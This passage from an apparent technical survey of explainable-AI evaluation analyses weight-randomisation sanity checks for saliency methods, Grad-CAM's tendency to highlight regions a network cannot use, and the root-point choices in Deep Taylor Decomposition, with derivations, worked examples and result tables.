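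Guided backpropagation gives exactly the same map for this model, because the signal arriving at every ReLU is 1 and so has no negative values to remove. The two methods differ only when the weights above the filters have mixed signs, as in the networks that Nie and colleagues analysed.

### The coding error

Sixt and colleagues obtained guided maps that differed from the published ones, and confirmed an error in the original code. This error kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical as the experimenters randomised the early layers, those nearest the input.

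With correct code, guided maps do depend on the early layers. This agrees with the experiments of Nie and colleagues, in which randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the map. The verdict on the later layers still holds, since the guided map stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last dense layer of VGG-16.

The error matters most for claims that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. The X-ray comparison suggests that it does, because every weight in the second network was random. Sixt and colleagues do not say whether the error affected that picture, so the comparison is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

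### Signs and shared zeros

The test's verdict on Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients depends on whether the experimenter keeps the signs of the scores. Suppose we multiply an image by each of two unrelated lists of random numbers, standing in for the gradients of two random networks. The signs of the two products are unrelated, so their expected correlation is zero. But bright pixels tend to get large scores in both, so the absolute values are correlated. Binder and colleagues report that Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly changed the verdict on Integrated Gradients from fail to pass by keeping the signs.

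Black backgrounds make the effect much stronger. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the pixels score zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and completely unrelated. Scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The zeros share the rank $q/2$, and the other ranks spread evenly from $q$ to 1, so the two groups differ by ½ on average. This difference produces all of the covariance, $q(1-q)/4$, while the spread among the nonzero scores adds $(1-q)^3/12$ to the variance. For a large image the rank correlation is therefore

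$$\frac{3q}{3q + (1-q)^2} .$$

When half the pixels are zero in both maps, the rank correlation between their absolute scores is 0.86, even if the nonzero scores are unrelated. In handwritten digits, about four-fifths of the pixels are background, which raises the correlation to 0.98. An experimenter who discards the signs could therefore conclude that a map did not depend on the weights when every nonzero score had changed at random.

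Keeping the signs can cause the opposite mistake, because a sign reversal in a positive-rule map then counts as a large change even though the pattern stays the same. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared the original map with both the new map and its inverse, and reported the higher similarity.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the similarity comes from multiplying by the input. They ran Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without the factor $x - x'$. Without it, the maps looked random from the third stage of the cascade onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the maps with the factor. Rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised. The full method therefore passes the test when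 measured by rank correlation but looks doubtful when measured by SSIM.

### Redesigned tasks

A map may also stay the same after randomisation because it was correct for both networks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network because its classification depends on it, so a sound method could mark the digit in both cases.

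They express this as a problem of confounding. The task determines which model the experimenter trains and also which images the experimenter uses for the comparison. To separate the effect of the model, they average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x) .$$

Here $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and model $M$, $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random model. The first experiment has two tasks. One is ordinary digit recognition. In the other, half the images are missing their bottom half, and the network has to detect which ones. If both tasks are equally common, an intact digit comes from the first with probability 2/3 and from the second with probability 1/3. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the maps for $M_t$ and $M'$ is close to zero on the first task but clearly visible on the second, so the average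 over the tasks is not zero.

In another experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both to 99 per cent accuracy. The gradient and guided backpropagation both marked the object that mattered to each network. They also placed pairs of ImageNet pictures side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to classify only the picture from one group of classes. Its accuracy was about 77 per cent. Both methods marked the espresso for this network and both halves of the image for a random network.

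These results refute the claim that guided maps never depend on the model, but they do not show that the maps depend on the later layers, because the random network differs from the trained one in its early layers too. Networks trained on different tasks also have different early filters, and a filter that does not respond to digits would remove them from a guided map. The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye. A stricter test would randomise only the last layers of the networks trained on these tasks, or keep the network unchanged and explain a different logit.

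### Text and object detectors

Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to recognise whether sentences from film reviews are positive. This time the scores from both versions of Integrated Gradients changed completely, with a median cosine similarity to the originals of about zero. They attribute this to how software scores text. The network represents each token by a list of hundreds of numbers, and the software computes the token's score by adding up one term for each number. With random gradients, the positive and negative terms largely cancel. The sum still tends to be larger for tokens whose lists are further from the baseline, but if those distances are similar, no pattern remains.

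They conclude that the maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. But they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, and the median rank correlation was near zero for both. The difference therefore comes mainly from visible structure, which a list of tokens does not have.

Randomisation also affected the two networks differently. Infidelity measures how badly a map predicts the effect of small changes to the input. For the full version of Integrated Gradients, it rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million on Inception during the cascade, but stayed below $10^{-16}$ on BERT. Some of the rise may only reflect larger outputs, but it suggests that a random Inception can be a far more erratic function than the trained one, which may be another reason the maps change.

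Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the test to three object detectors. They scored the change in the maps for 15 images by eye, using criteria such as a change of texture. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5. They conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method.

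Part of this result follows from the definition of guided backpropagation. The method removes negative values at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there it behaves like the plain gradient. On Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the SSIM. The verdict is unclear, since the figure captions describe Faster R-CNN as failing while the text concludes that every method passed. Both readings are possible because there is no agreed threshold.

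### A conflict with occlusion tests

Binder and colleagues found that the randomisation test ranks methods very differently from occlusion tests, a kind of removal test. For each map, they replaced the image's 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with patches from a blurred copy and recorded how far the predicted probability fell. They tested ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 on 1,000 ImageNet images. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although those three had beaten guided backpropagation in the randomisation test.

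The two results are compatible. On a photograph of a single object, a copy of the object's outlines can locate pixels that matter to the output even if the method never uses the later layers. The blurring test may also favour such a copy, because blurring removes edges and texture but leaves a patch of clear sky almost unchanged. An edge detector would be a useful control, but the comparison did not include one. Other removal tests can also give conflicting results. Sixt and colleagues cite an experiment that retrained the network after removing the highlighted pixels, in which guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did equally badly, and worse than a random choice of pixels.

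Binder and colleagues mainly blame the randomisation test. They argue that it rewards noise and penalises maps for keeping what a correct explanation should keep.

### Why noise scores best

For two patches $A$ and $B$ from the same place in two maps, SSIM is

$$\frac{C_1 + 2ab}{C_1 + a^2 + b^2}\times\frac{C_2 + 2c}{C_2 + s^2 + t^2} ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the means of the two patches, $s^2$ and $t^2$ their variances and $c$ their covariance, while $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants. If the covariance cannot be negative, the expression is closest to zero when the covariance is zero. Unrelated noise achieves this. With variances of 0.05 and the common choice $C_2 = 0.0009$, the second factor is 0.504 for maps with a correlation of one half and 0.009 for unrelated ones.

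This is Theorem 1 of Binder and colleagues. Its statement fixes only the means, but it should also fix the variances, as the proof does, because larger variances would lower the value further. The conclusion still holds, and the calibration by Adebayo and colleagues supports it, since their comparisons with random maps gave an SSIM near zero.

Rank correlation and mean squared error have the same weakness. If each map is first scaled so that its scores have a mean square of 1, two unrelated maps with mean zero are at an expected squared distance of 2. The gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this value in the experiments. (In discussing ranks, Binder and colleagues state that two maps have a non-negative rank covariance exactly when their scores do. The lists (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 100) and (5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 100) are a counterexample, though the theorem does not need the claim.)

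A program that ignores the network and prints fresh random numbers would therefore get a perfect score. Running it twice on the same trained network would reveal the problem, because its map would change there too. This check does not detect the noise in the plain gradient, because that noise is a fixed function of the weights. In deep ReLU networks, gradients vary so erratically with the input that they resemble noise, and the test cannot distinguish a change in this noise from a meaningful response to the new weights.

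### What a correct map should keep

When randomisation cascades from the top, the lower layers keep their trained weights until the last stages. Until then, the network is $g(\phi(x))$, with trained lower layers $\phi$ and random upper layers $g$. If $\phi$ does not depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever $g$ is, so a correct map scores that pixel zero both before and after randomisation. By the formula for shared zeros, if $\phi$ does not depend on a third of the pixels, two maps that are positive and unrelated on the remaining pixels have a rank correlation of 0.69.

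Binder and colleagues illustrated this on VGG-16 by replacing all weights above layer 12 with five different random sets. Their composite LRP maps still gave low scores to a lake and to grass, and still marked a fish's outline and a golf ball. The argument explains why similarity should stay above zero, but not why SSIM would be close to 1, which requires that the scores of the remaining pixels hardly change either.

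Skip connections preserve more, because each block in a ResNet adds its result to a copy of its input, and that copy survives when the experimenter randomises a layer inside the block. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their old values. The LRP map barely changed, and the part that had passed through the skip connection was almost identical. A completely different map would have been misleading, because the network itself had not changed completely. This objection is strongest when only one layer is random. It is weaker in the cascade, where the final dense layer is already random and the old logits are lost.

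### Why large activations stay dominant

The last part of the analysis covers any ReLU network. A neuron in the lowest randomised layer receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones from the trained layer below. If each large activation is at least $K$ times every small one, how likely are the small ones together to contribute more than the large ones?

The new weights are independent normal values with mean zero. The total contribution of the large activations, $S_L = \sum w_i x_i$, is then also normal with mean zero, and its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared activations. The same holds for the total $S_S$ of the small ones. The ratio of two such independent totals follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, whose width is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Because of the factor $K$, this width is at most

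$$\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}} .$$

If the large activations make a positive contribution, the chance that the small ones match or exceed it is therefore at most

$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right) .$$

If we compare the top tenth of the activations with the bottom half, $n_S/n_L = 5$, and the bound is about 7 per cent for $K = 10$ and about 20 per cent for $K = 3$. Binder and colleagues estimated such probabilities from the activations of their three networks and found them low.

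Their Theorem 2 presents this expression as the probability, but the proof gives only an upper bound. The theorem also describes the joint event that $S_L$ is positive and $S_S$ exceeds it, which is half as likely as the conditional event. Both corrections strengthen the argument because they make small activations even less likely to win.

The step from activations to maps is weaker. Binder and colleagues use a monotonicity property: if two inputs feed only one neuron and both contribute positively, the input with the larger contribution gets the larger score. They prove it for gradient × input, for Shapley values (which average an input's effect over all groups of other inputs) and for a family of LRP rules, but it is false for guided backpropagation. For example, activations of 10 and 1 with weights of 1 and 5 contribute 10 and 5, but guided backpropagation passes back signals in the ratio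 1 to 5. The theorem therefore does not explain why guided backpropagation's maps survive randomisation. A better explanation is that filters that fire on a patch tend to resemble it.

Gradient × input does have the property, but its maps changed much more than the LRP maps did. Large activations alone cannot explain that difference, so most of it must come from noise in the gradient.

### Proposed repairs

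Binder and colleagues suggest comparing maps only at pixels to which the lower layers respond, which would remove the shared zeros. They also suggest leaving out the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They concede that both fixes are hard to define formally or must be adapted to each architecture, whereas the original test works on any network. Randomising the layers from the bottom up, which Adebayo and colleagues tried in an appendix, might also be more informative, because it destroys the large activations first.

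Sixt and colleagues' comparison of two classes avoids several of the randomisation test's problems because it doesn't use an erratic random network. Shared zeros can still raise the similarity, however.

Anna Hedström has published code for a later re-examination of the test, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

### What a failure and a pass show

A failure is informative if the output changed, the similarity between the maps before and after randomisation does not come from shared zeros or discarded signs, and a correct map should have changed. The map then contains little or no information about the randomised weights, at least for the images tested, so a user cannot rely on it to find a fault in those layers. It may still show what the lower layers respond to. If a theorem predicts the failure, as for the positive rule, there is reason to expect it on other images and networks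 that meet the theorem's conditions.

Passing the randomisation test shows only that a heat map depends on the network's weights in some way. Noise also passes, and so does Grad-CAM, although it can mark regions that cannot affect the network's output. Binder and colleagues therefore accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map, but reject it as a way to rank the methods that pass.

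The table compares the theoretical predictions with the test results for image classifiers.

| Method | Prediction | Result of randomising weights | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noise in a random network, so the map changes | Changed | Yes |
| Gradient × input and z-rule | Scores change, but multiplying by the input leaves traces of the image | Changed, though absolute values can look similar | Yes |
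| Integrated Gradients | As for gradient × input | Depends on signs and similarity measure | Yes |
| Positive rule | Later layers barely affect the pattern | Nearly unchanged, sometimes with signs reversed | Yes |
| PatternAttribution | No complete proof | Nearly unchanged, sometimes with signs reversed | Nothing to compare |
| DeepLIFT | Exchange between positive and negative relevance keeps the map sensitive | Changed | Yes |
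| Guided backpropagation | Copies parts of the image selected by the early filters | Nearly unchanged for later layers, changed for early ones in the corrected code | Yes, after the correction |
| Grad-CAM | Later layers set the weights of the sum, so the map changes | Changed | Yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Strength of regions changes, fine detail remains | Failed, but in maps affected by the coding error | Unclear |

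## A proof and a matching experiment: Grad-CAM marks regions the network cannot see

Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, but it can give high scores to parts of an image that have no connection to the output. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) proves this for a small network with random weights and reports the same fault in a trained image classifier.

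### One weight for each channel

In a convolutional layer, the results of one filter at all positions form a grid, called a channel. Write $B_v(p)$ for the activation of channel $v$ at position $p$, with $V$ channels and $n$ positions. Grad-CAM, which users normally apply to the last convolutional layer, gives each channel a weight by averaging the derivatives of the logit over all positions. It then adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part:

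$$\alpha_v = \frac1n \sum_{p} \frac{\partial f}{\partial B_v(p)}, \qquad G(p) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{v=1}^{V} \alpha_v B_v(p)\Big).$$

Software enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and lays it over the picture.

In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) traced the fault to the averaging. An example with two channels and two positions shows this. The classifier is a single linear layer that reads only the upper position.

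| | Activation, upper | Activation, lower | Classifier weight, upper | Classifier weight, lower | Average weight α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Channel 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The logit is $3\cdot1 - 1\cdot2 = 1$, whatever the values at the lower position. Grad-CAM nevertheless gives the lower position a score of $1.5\cdot4 - 0.5\cdot1 = 5.5$, eleven times the upper position's score of $1.5\cdot1 - 0.5\cdot2 = 0.5$.

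If we move the weights 3 and −1 to the lower position and put zeros at the upper one, the averages and the map stay the same, although the classifier now uses the opposite half of the image. Grad-CAM can still pass the randomisation test because drawing new weights changes the averages and therefore the map. The test never moves the same weights to other positions.

Draelos and Carin proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then sums over the channels. This is gradient × input with the last convolutional layer in place of the image. In the example, it gives 1 to the upper position and 0 to the lower. When a network ends in a single dense layer, the HiResCAM scores at the last convolutional layer, before any negative scores are dropped, sum to the logit minus its bias.

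### The theorem for a masked network

The example shows that the fault can occur, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues wanted to know whether it is typical. Their network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters and no biases, then a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer that computes the logit. They set every linear weight attached to the lower half of the pooled grid to zero, so the lower half of the image cannot affect the logit, apart from a narrow strip that filters at the boundary still reach. They draw the filter values and the remaining linear weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$.

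Let $n'$ be the number of positions after pooling and $m_p$ the image patch under position $p$. For more than 20 filters, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb E[G(p)] \;\ge\; \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{n'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{n}\,\|m_p\| .$$

The bound depends only on the length of the patch, whether the patch is in the visible half or the masked half, so Grad-CAM's expected score is positive wherever the image isn't black.

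The proof separates the two sources of randomness. Max-pooling passes each derivative back to exactly one position, so $\alpha_v$ is the sum of channel $v$'s linear weights divided by $n$. Half of those weights are zero and the others are normal, which makes $\alpha_v$ normal with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2 n'/(2n^2)$. The activations depend on the filters alone. With the filters held fixed, the weighted sum at position $p$ is therefore also normal with mean 0, and its variance is $\tau^2 n'/(2n^2)$ times $Y = \sum_v B_v(p)^2$. The positive part of such a variable averages its standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, which gives an exact formula:

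$$\mathbb E[G(p)] = \frac{\tau\sqrt{n'}}{2\sqrt\pi\, n}\;\mathbb E\big[\sqrt Y\big] .$$

We still need to show that $Y$ is rarely small. Each filter's response to the patch is normal with standard deviation $\tau\|m_p\|$, so $Y$ has mean $V\tau^2\|m_p\|^2/2$. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a variable is far from its mean, $Y$ falls below half its mean with probability at most $20/V$. The theorem follows from ignoring those cases and using half the mean as a lower bound on $Y$ in all others.

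The proof is sound. It needs the condition on the number of filters only because it uses Chebyshev's inequality. The exact formula is positive even for one filter, as long as the patch is not entirely black. With 100 filters, the true expectation is about 1.8 times the bound.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that Grad-CAM highlights every part of the image with some activity. This goes further than their theorem, which concerns an average over random networks. In these networks, the weighted sum at any given position is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM's final step sets negative values to zero. Any given position therefore scores zero in at least half of the random networks. They defend the use of random weights by citing work in which, under certain conditions, networks stay close to their starting point during training. Their experiment is better evidence about trained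 networks.

### A trained network with a dead zone

The experiment used VGG-16 with its last pooling layer removed, which left a final grid of 14×14 positions. In the first dense layer, all weights from the lowest nine rows of this grid were set to zero and kept there throughout training on ImageNet. The rows above still receive information from pixels lower in the image, so the region that cannot affect the output is smaller than nine grid rows. It covers the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows, or 24 per cent of the image. The masked network classified 66.5 per cent of validation images correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for the same network without the mask.

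Each test image contains two animals of the same class, one of them in the dead zone. For the dataset STACK-MIX, Taimeskhanov and colleagues joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. For STACK-GEN, they used DALL·E 3 to generate images of one animal stacked on another and cropped the results to fit. Each dataset has one image for each of 100 classes.

They divided the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the scores in the dead zone by the norm of the whole map. A correct map gives 0, and a map with the same score everywhere gives about 0.49. The table shows the averages multiplied by 100.

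| Method | How it weights a channel | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average derivative | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive derivatives, rescaled by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | Average derivative, counting active positions more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | Output when the channel's map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | Relative drop in the logit without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
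| Opti-CAM | Weights optimised to keep the logit high on the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | Main pattern in the activations, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | A separate weight at every position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A value of 22.7 means that about 5 per cent of the map's sum of squares lies in the dead zone. Grad-CAM therefore marks the unseen animal more weakly than a uniform map would, though results varied widely between images (the standard deviation on STACK-MIX was 13.4). Grad-CAM probably marks the unseen animal because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. A channel that responds to fur on the upper animal also responds to fur on the lower one, and Grad-CAM gives the whole channel a single weight.

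Better estimates of the channel weights do not solve the problem. AblationCAM measures the exact change in the logit when a channel is removed. In the two-channel example, removing channel 1 lowers the logit by 3 and removing channel 2 raises it by 2, so the weights are 3 and −2. The map is then $3\cdot1 - 2\cdot2 = -1$ at the upper position, which is clipped to 0, and $3\cdot4 - 2\cdot1 = 10$ at the lower one, so it highlights only the position that the classifier ignores.

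HiResCAM had to give zeros in the masked rows, because every derivative there is zero. But it left 61 per cent of the image blank, when only 24 per cent could not affect the logit. The other blank pixels can affect the logit through higher positions in the final grid, and HiResCAM shows their influence at those positions. Even its map is therefore accurate only for the final grid, not for the image's pixels.

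### Grids of disconnected images

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, had already built a test in which the architecture determines which regions can affect an output. They arranged four ImageNet images that the network classified with at least 99 per cent confidence in a 2×2 grid. In their DiFull setting, each image passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, so no image can influence another's logit. The top-left and bottom-right images belong to the same class, so the test shows whether a method marks everything that looks like the class or only what the head could use.

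Rao and colleagues compared DiFull with an ordinary grid test, GridPG, in which the network processes all four images together. Both tests measure the share of positive scores that falls in the correct cell. In GridPG, a score outside that cell may not be an error. If a map for one dog also marks a second dog, the network may have used features of both. In DiFull, any score outside the correct cell is an error. The researchers computed 2,000 maps per method in each setting, on VGG-11 and ResNet-18.

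The gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect on DiFull, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected image is zero. They did poorly at the input layer on GridPG, where positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, AblationCAM and ScoreCAM marked both images of the repeated class and did worse on DiFull than on GridPG. Layer-CAM, which does not average over positions, avoided this mistake. Sliding a blank square over the image also worked well on DiFull. RISE, which blanks out many random regions at once, did poorly in every setting, because pixels outside the cell share masks with pixels inside it.

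Guided backpropagation does well when the architecture disconnects part of the image, but its maps hardly change when the later layers are given new weights. Grad-CAM's maps do change with those weights, but they can mark regions the network cannot see. The two tests check different properties, and a method needs both properties to be a reliable guide to what a network used. Researchers still sometimes rely on only one of the tests. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM's maps for a plant-disease classifier collapsed when the weights in the later layers were random, and concludes that the maps' localisation comes from the learned weights. That conclusion is fair, but the result cannot show that the classifier used every spot the maps marked.

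Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot check the scores inside the correct cell, where pure noise would do as well as an accurate map. They also found that much of Grad-CAM's advantage on GridPG comes from users applying it at the final convolutional layer. At that layer, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients located the correct cell about as well. On VGG-11, blurring the pixel-level maps of Integrated Gradients made them better than Grad-CAM's final-layer maps. Blurring gradient × input maps did not help on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations and can change their signs.

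An extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), found the same trends on deeper networks such as VGG-19 and ResNet-152. It also added LRP, which could beat every other method, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters.

### What a coarse map can promise

*Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the method's output as a "coarse localization map" of the regions that matter for a prediction, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) recommends the method for "coarse attribution" in convolutional networks. This coarseness can explain a blurred border, but not the errors in the masked VGG-16 or DiFull. In the VGG-16, each grid position covers 16×16 pixels and the dead zone is more than three positions high. In DiFull, the wrongly marked image is in the opposite corner.

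A better defence of Grad-CAM rests on the network's architecture. According to *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026), modern image classifiers widely use global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the last dense layer. The derivative is then the same at every position, so Grad-CAM changes nothing by averaging it. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at the last convolutional layer of such networks, which include ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) uses the same fact in a network that assigns each final channel to one class, where Grad-CAM reduces to a plain average of the class's channels.

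This limits which networks the theorem applies to. Taimeskhanov and colleagues justify their single linear layer by noting that it has been standard since ResNet, but ResNet pools globally before that layer and their network does not. An ordinary ResNet doesn't have the fault at its last convolutional layer. ResNet-18 showed the fault in DiFull because each head pooled over only one of the four images. The fault can also appear when a user applies Grad-CAM to an earlier layer, where derivatives differ between positions.

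For networks without global pooling, Grad-CAM's errors can mislead users. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which Grad-CAM marked the heart and body wall as the evidence for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM marked the lungs. These errors may be hard to notice because they often make a map look better. On ordinary photographs, with a ResNet-34 variant that had no global pooling, crowd workers judged Grad-CAM's maps larger, rounder and more focused on the object than HiResCAM's for most classes. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines (31.8 against 29.1 per cent). Spreading the score over the whole object is useful to someone who wants to outline it. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of class activation methods, advises against treating them as interchangeable because each shows something different. Grad-CAM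 shows where the features that favour a class are active, whether or not the classifier uses them at that location.

### Later tests with a known answer

A network trained on artificial data may not use the features the experimenter planted. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this uncertainty by setting the weights by hand, so they knew which features the network used and which it could not use. They reason that a method that fails in this controlled setting may also be unreliable elsewhere. However, hand-built networks may not resemble trained ones.

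*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) extends the idea of disconnected regions to networks that predict a direction or a rotation. One half of the image determines the direction of an output vector, and the other half, processed in a separate branch, determines only its length. The final step discards the length, so any score in the second half is an error. The second half still changes the network's raw output, which makes the test stricter than DiFull. A method that explains the raw output instead of the final prediction can fail the test even if its derivatives are exact.

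*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) deals with segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Its method weights each position separately, as HiResCAM does, and combines the result with evidence from changing regions of the image and observing the output. The paper criticises two earlier adaptations of Grad-CAM to segmentation because their developers checked the maps only by eye.

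## A derivation offered as a justification: Deep Taylor Decomposition

Deep Taylor Decomposition uses algebra to support rules for passing relevance backwards, whereas most of the earlier proofs expose weaknesses in such rules. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017) noted in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* that LRP's rules had been chosen mainly by heuristics. They set out to derive the rules from the Taylor expansion, a standard tool of calculus. One result was the positive rule. Sixt and colleagues later found that the maps it produces hardly depend on a network's later layers.

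### Expanding around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point $\tilde x$ by a linear function:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x}\,(x_p - \tilde x_p) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the approximation. Montavon and colleagues choose a root point, an input for which $f(\tilde x) = 0$. Each term of the sum then becomes the score of one pixel. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the scores sum to the logit.

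Montavon and colleagues call the choice of root the method's "one free variable". They say a good root removes whatever made the network detect the object but otherwise stays close to the image. For a ReLU network, the error is zero if the root lies in the same linear region as the image, meaning a connected set of inputs over which the gradient is constant. A root outside that region can have a very different gradient from the image.

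Finding the nearest root of a deep network takes a slow search that may fail. The root is also often so close to the image that a viewer cannot see the difference. An early version of the work, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), proposes replacing this one intractable expansion with many simple ones, one per neuron. The method treats the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron as a function of the activations $h_i$ in the layer below, chooses a root $\tilde h^{(j)}$ for that function, and adds up what each lower neuron receives:

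$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial R_j}{\partial h_i}\Big|_{\tilde h^{(j)}}\,\big(h_i - \tilde h_i^{(j)}\big) .$$

It repeats this step layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

### One neuron with five roots

Consider a neuron that computes $\max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ and receives the inputs (1, 2, 1). Its activation is 3, and suppose its relevance is also 3. The neuron is linear until it switches off, so an expansion around any point where its value just reaches zero is exact. There are infinitely many such points. Here are five of them:

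| Choice of root | Root point | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest root (the $w^2$-rule) | (0, 1.5, 1.5) | (2, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Shrink the inputs with positive weights (the positive rule) | (0.25, 0.5, 1) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) |
| Move towards the limits of the pixel range, here 0 and 4 | (0.57, 1.14, 2.29) | (0.86, 0.86, 1.29) |
| The origin (the z-rule) | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −1) |
| Raise only the third input | (1, 2, 4) | (0, 0, 3) |

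In the second row, for example, the first input falls by 0.75 and its weight is 2, so its score is 1.5. The third input does not change, so its score is zero. In the last row, the third input gets all the relevance even though its weight is negative. This happens because the expansion compares the input's actual value of 1 with a value of 4, which would have switched the neuron off.

If $v$ is the direction in which we move from the inputs to the root, the scores are

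$$R_i = \frac{w_i v_i}{\sum_m w_m v_m}\,R_j .$$

For the positive rule, $v$ contains the inputs with positive weights and has zeros elsewhere, so each $w_i v_i$ is a positive contribution. To divide the relevance into other shares $s_i$, we can set $v_i = s_i/w_i$. The denominator is then the sum of the shares, which is 1, and the score of input $i$ is $s_i R_j$. So as long as the weights are not zero, we can justify any division of the relevance by choosing a suitable root.

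Montavon and colleagues choose a root mainly according to which values the inputs can take. If the inputs can be any number, they take the nearest root. If the inputs come from ReLUs, and so cannot be negative, the nearest root may be out of range, and finding the nearest one within range can be difficult. They therefore search only the segment between the actual inputs and the point where all inputs with positive weights are set to zero. In the example, this segment runs from (1, 2, 1) to (0, 0, 1), and the neuron's value before the ReLU falls from 3 to −1, so it passes through zero on the way. The same is true of every active neuron without a positive bias. The root on this segment gives the positive rule.

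But the nearest root in the example, (0, 1.5, 1.5), has no negative entries either. It lies 1.22 away from the inputs, while the positive rule's root lies 1.68 away. Choosing the root closest to the data would therefore give the $w^2$-rule here. The positive rule comes from limiting the search to one segment for convenience, and this limit is why inputs with negative weights get no relevance.

Montavon and colleagues also want a map to be complete and to contain no negative scores. They prove that the first three rules in the table produce such maps for a single layer of ReLUs followed by a sum, when the inputs are in the range each rule was designed for. They acknowledge that many different maps have both properties.

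### From one neuron to a deep network

In a deep network, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it. The simplest version of the method treats this relevance as the neuron's activation times a constant. Every neuron can then be treated like the one in the example, and the constant cancels from the formula for the scores. Montavon and colleagues argue that this constant depends on a sum over many neurons, so changing the inputs of one neuron should have little effect on it. However, it also depends on relevances from higher layers, which can change.

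Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that no such constant can hold for every input. They accept that one could hold locally, if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, but the method does not ensure this.

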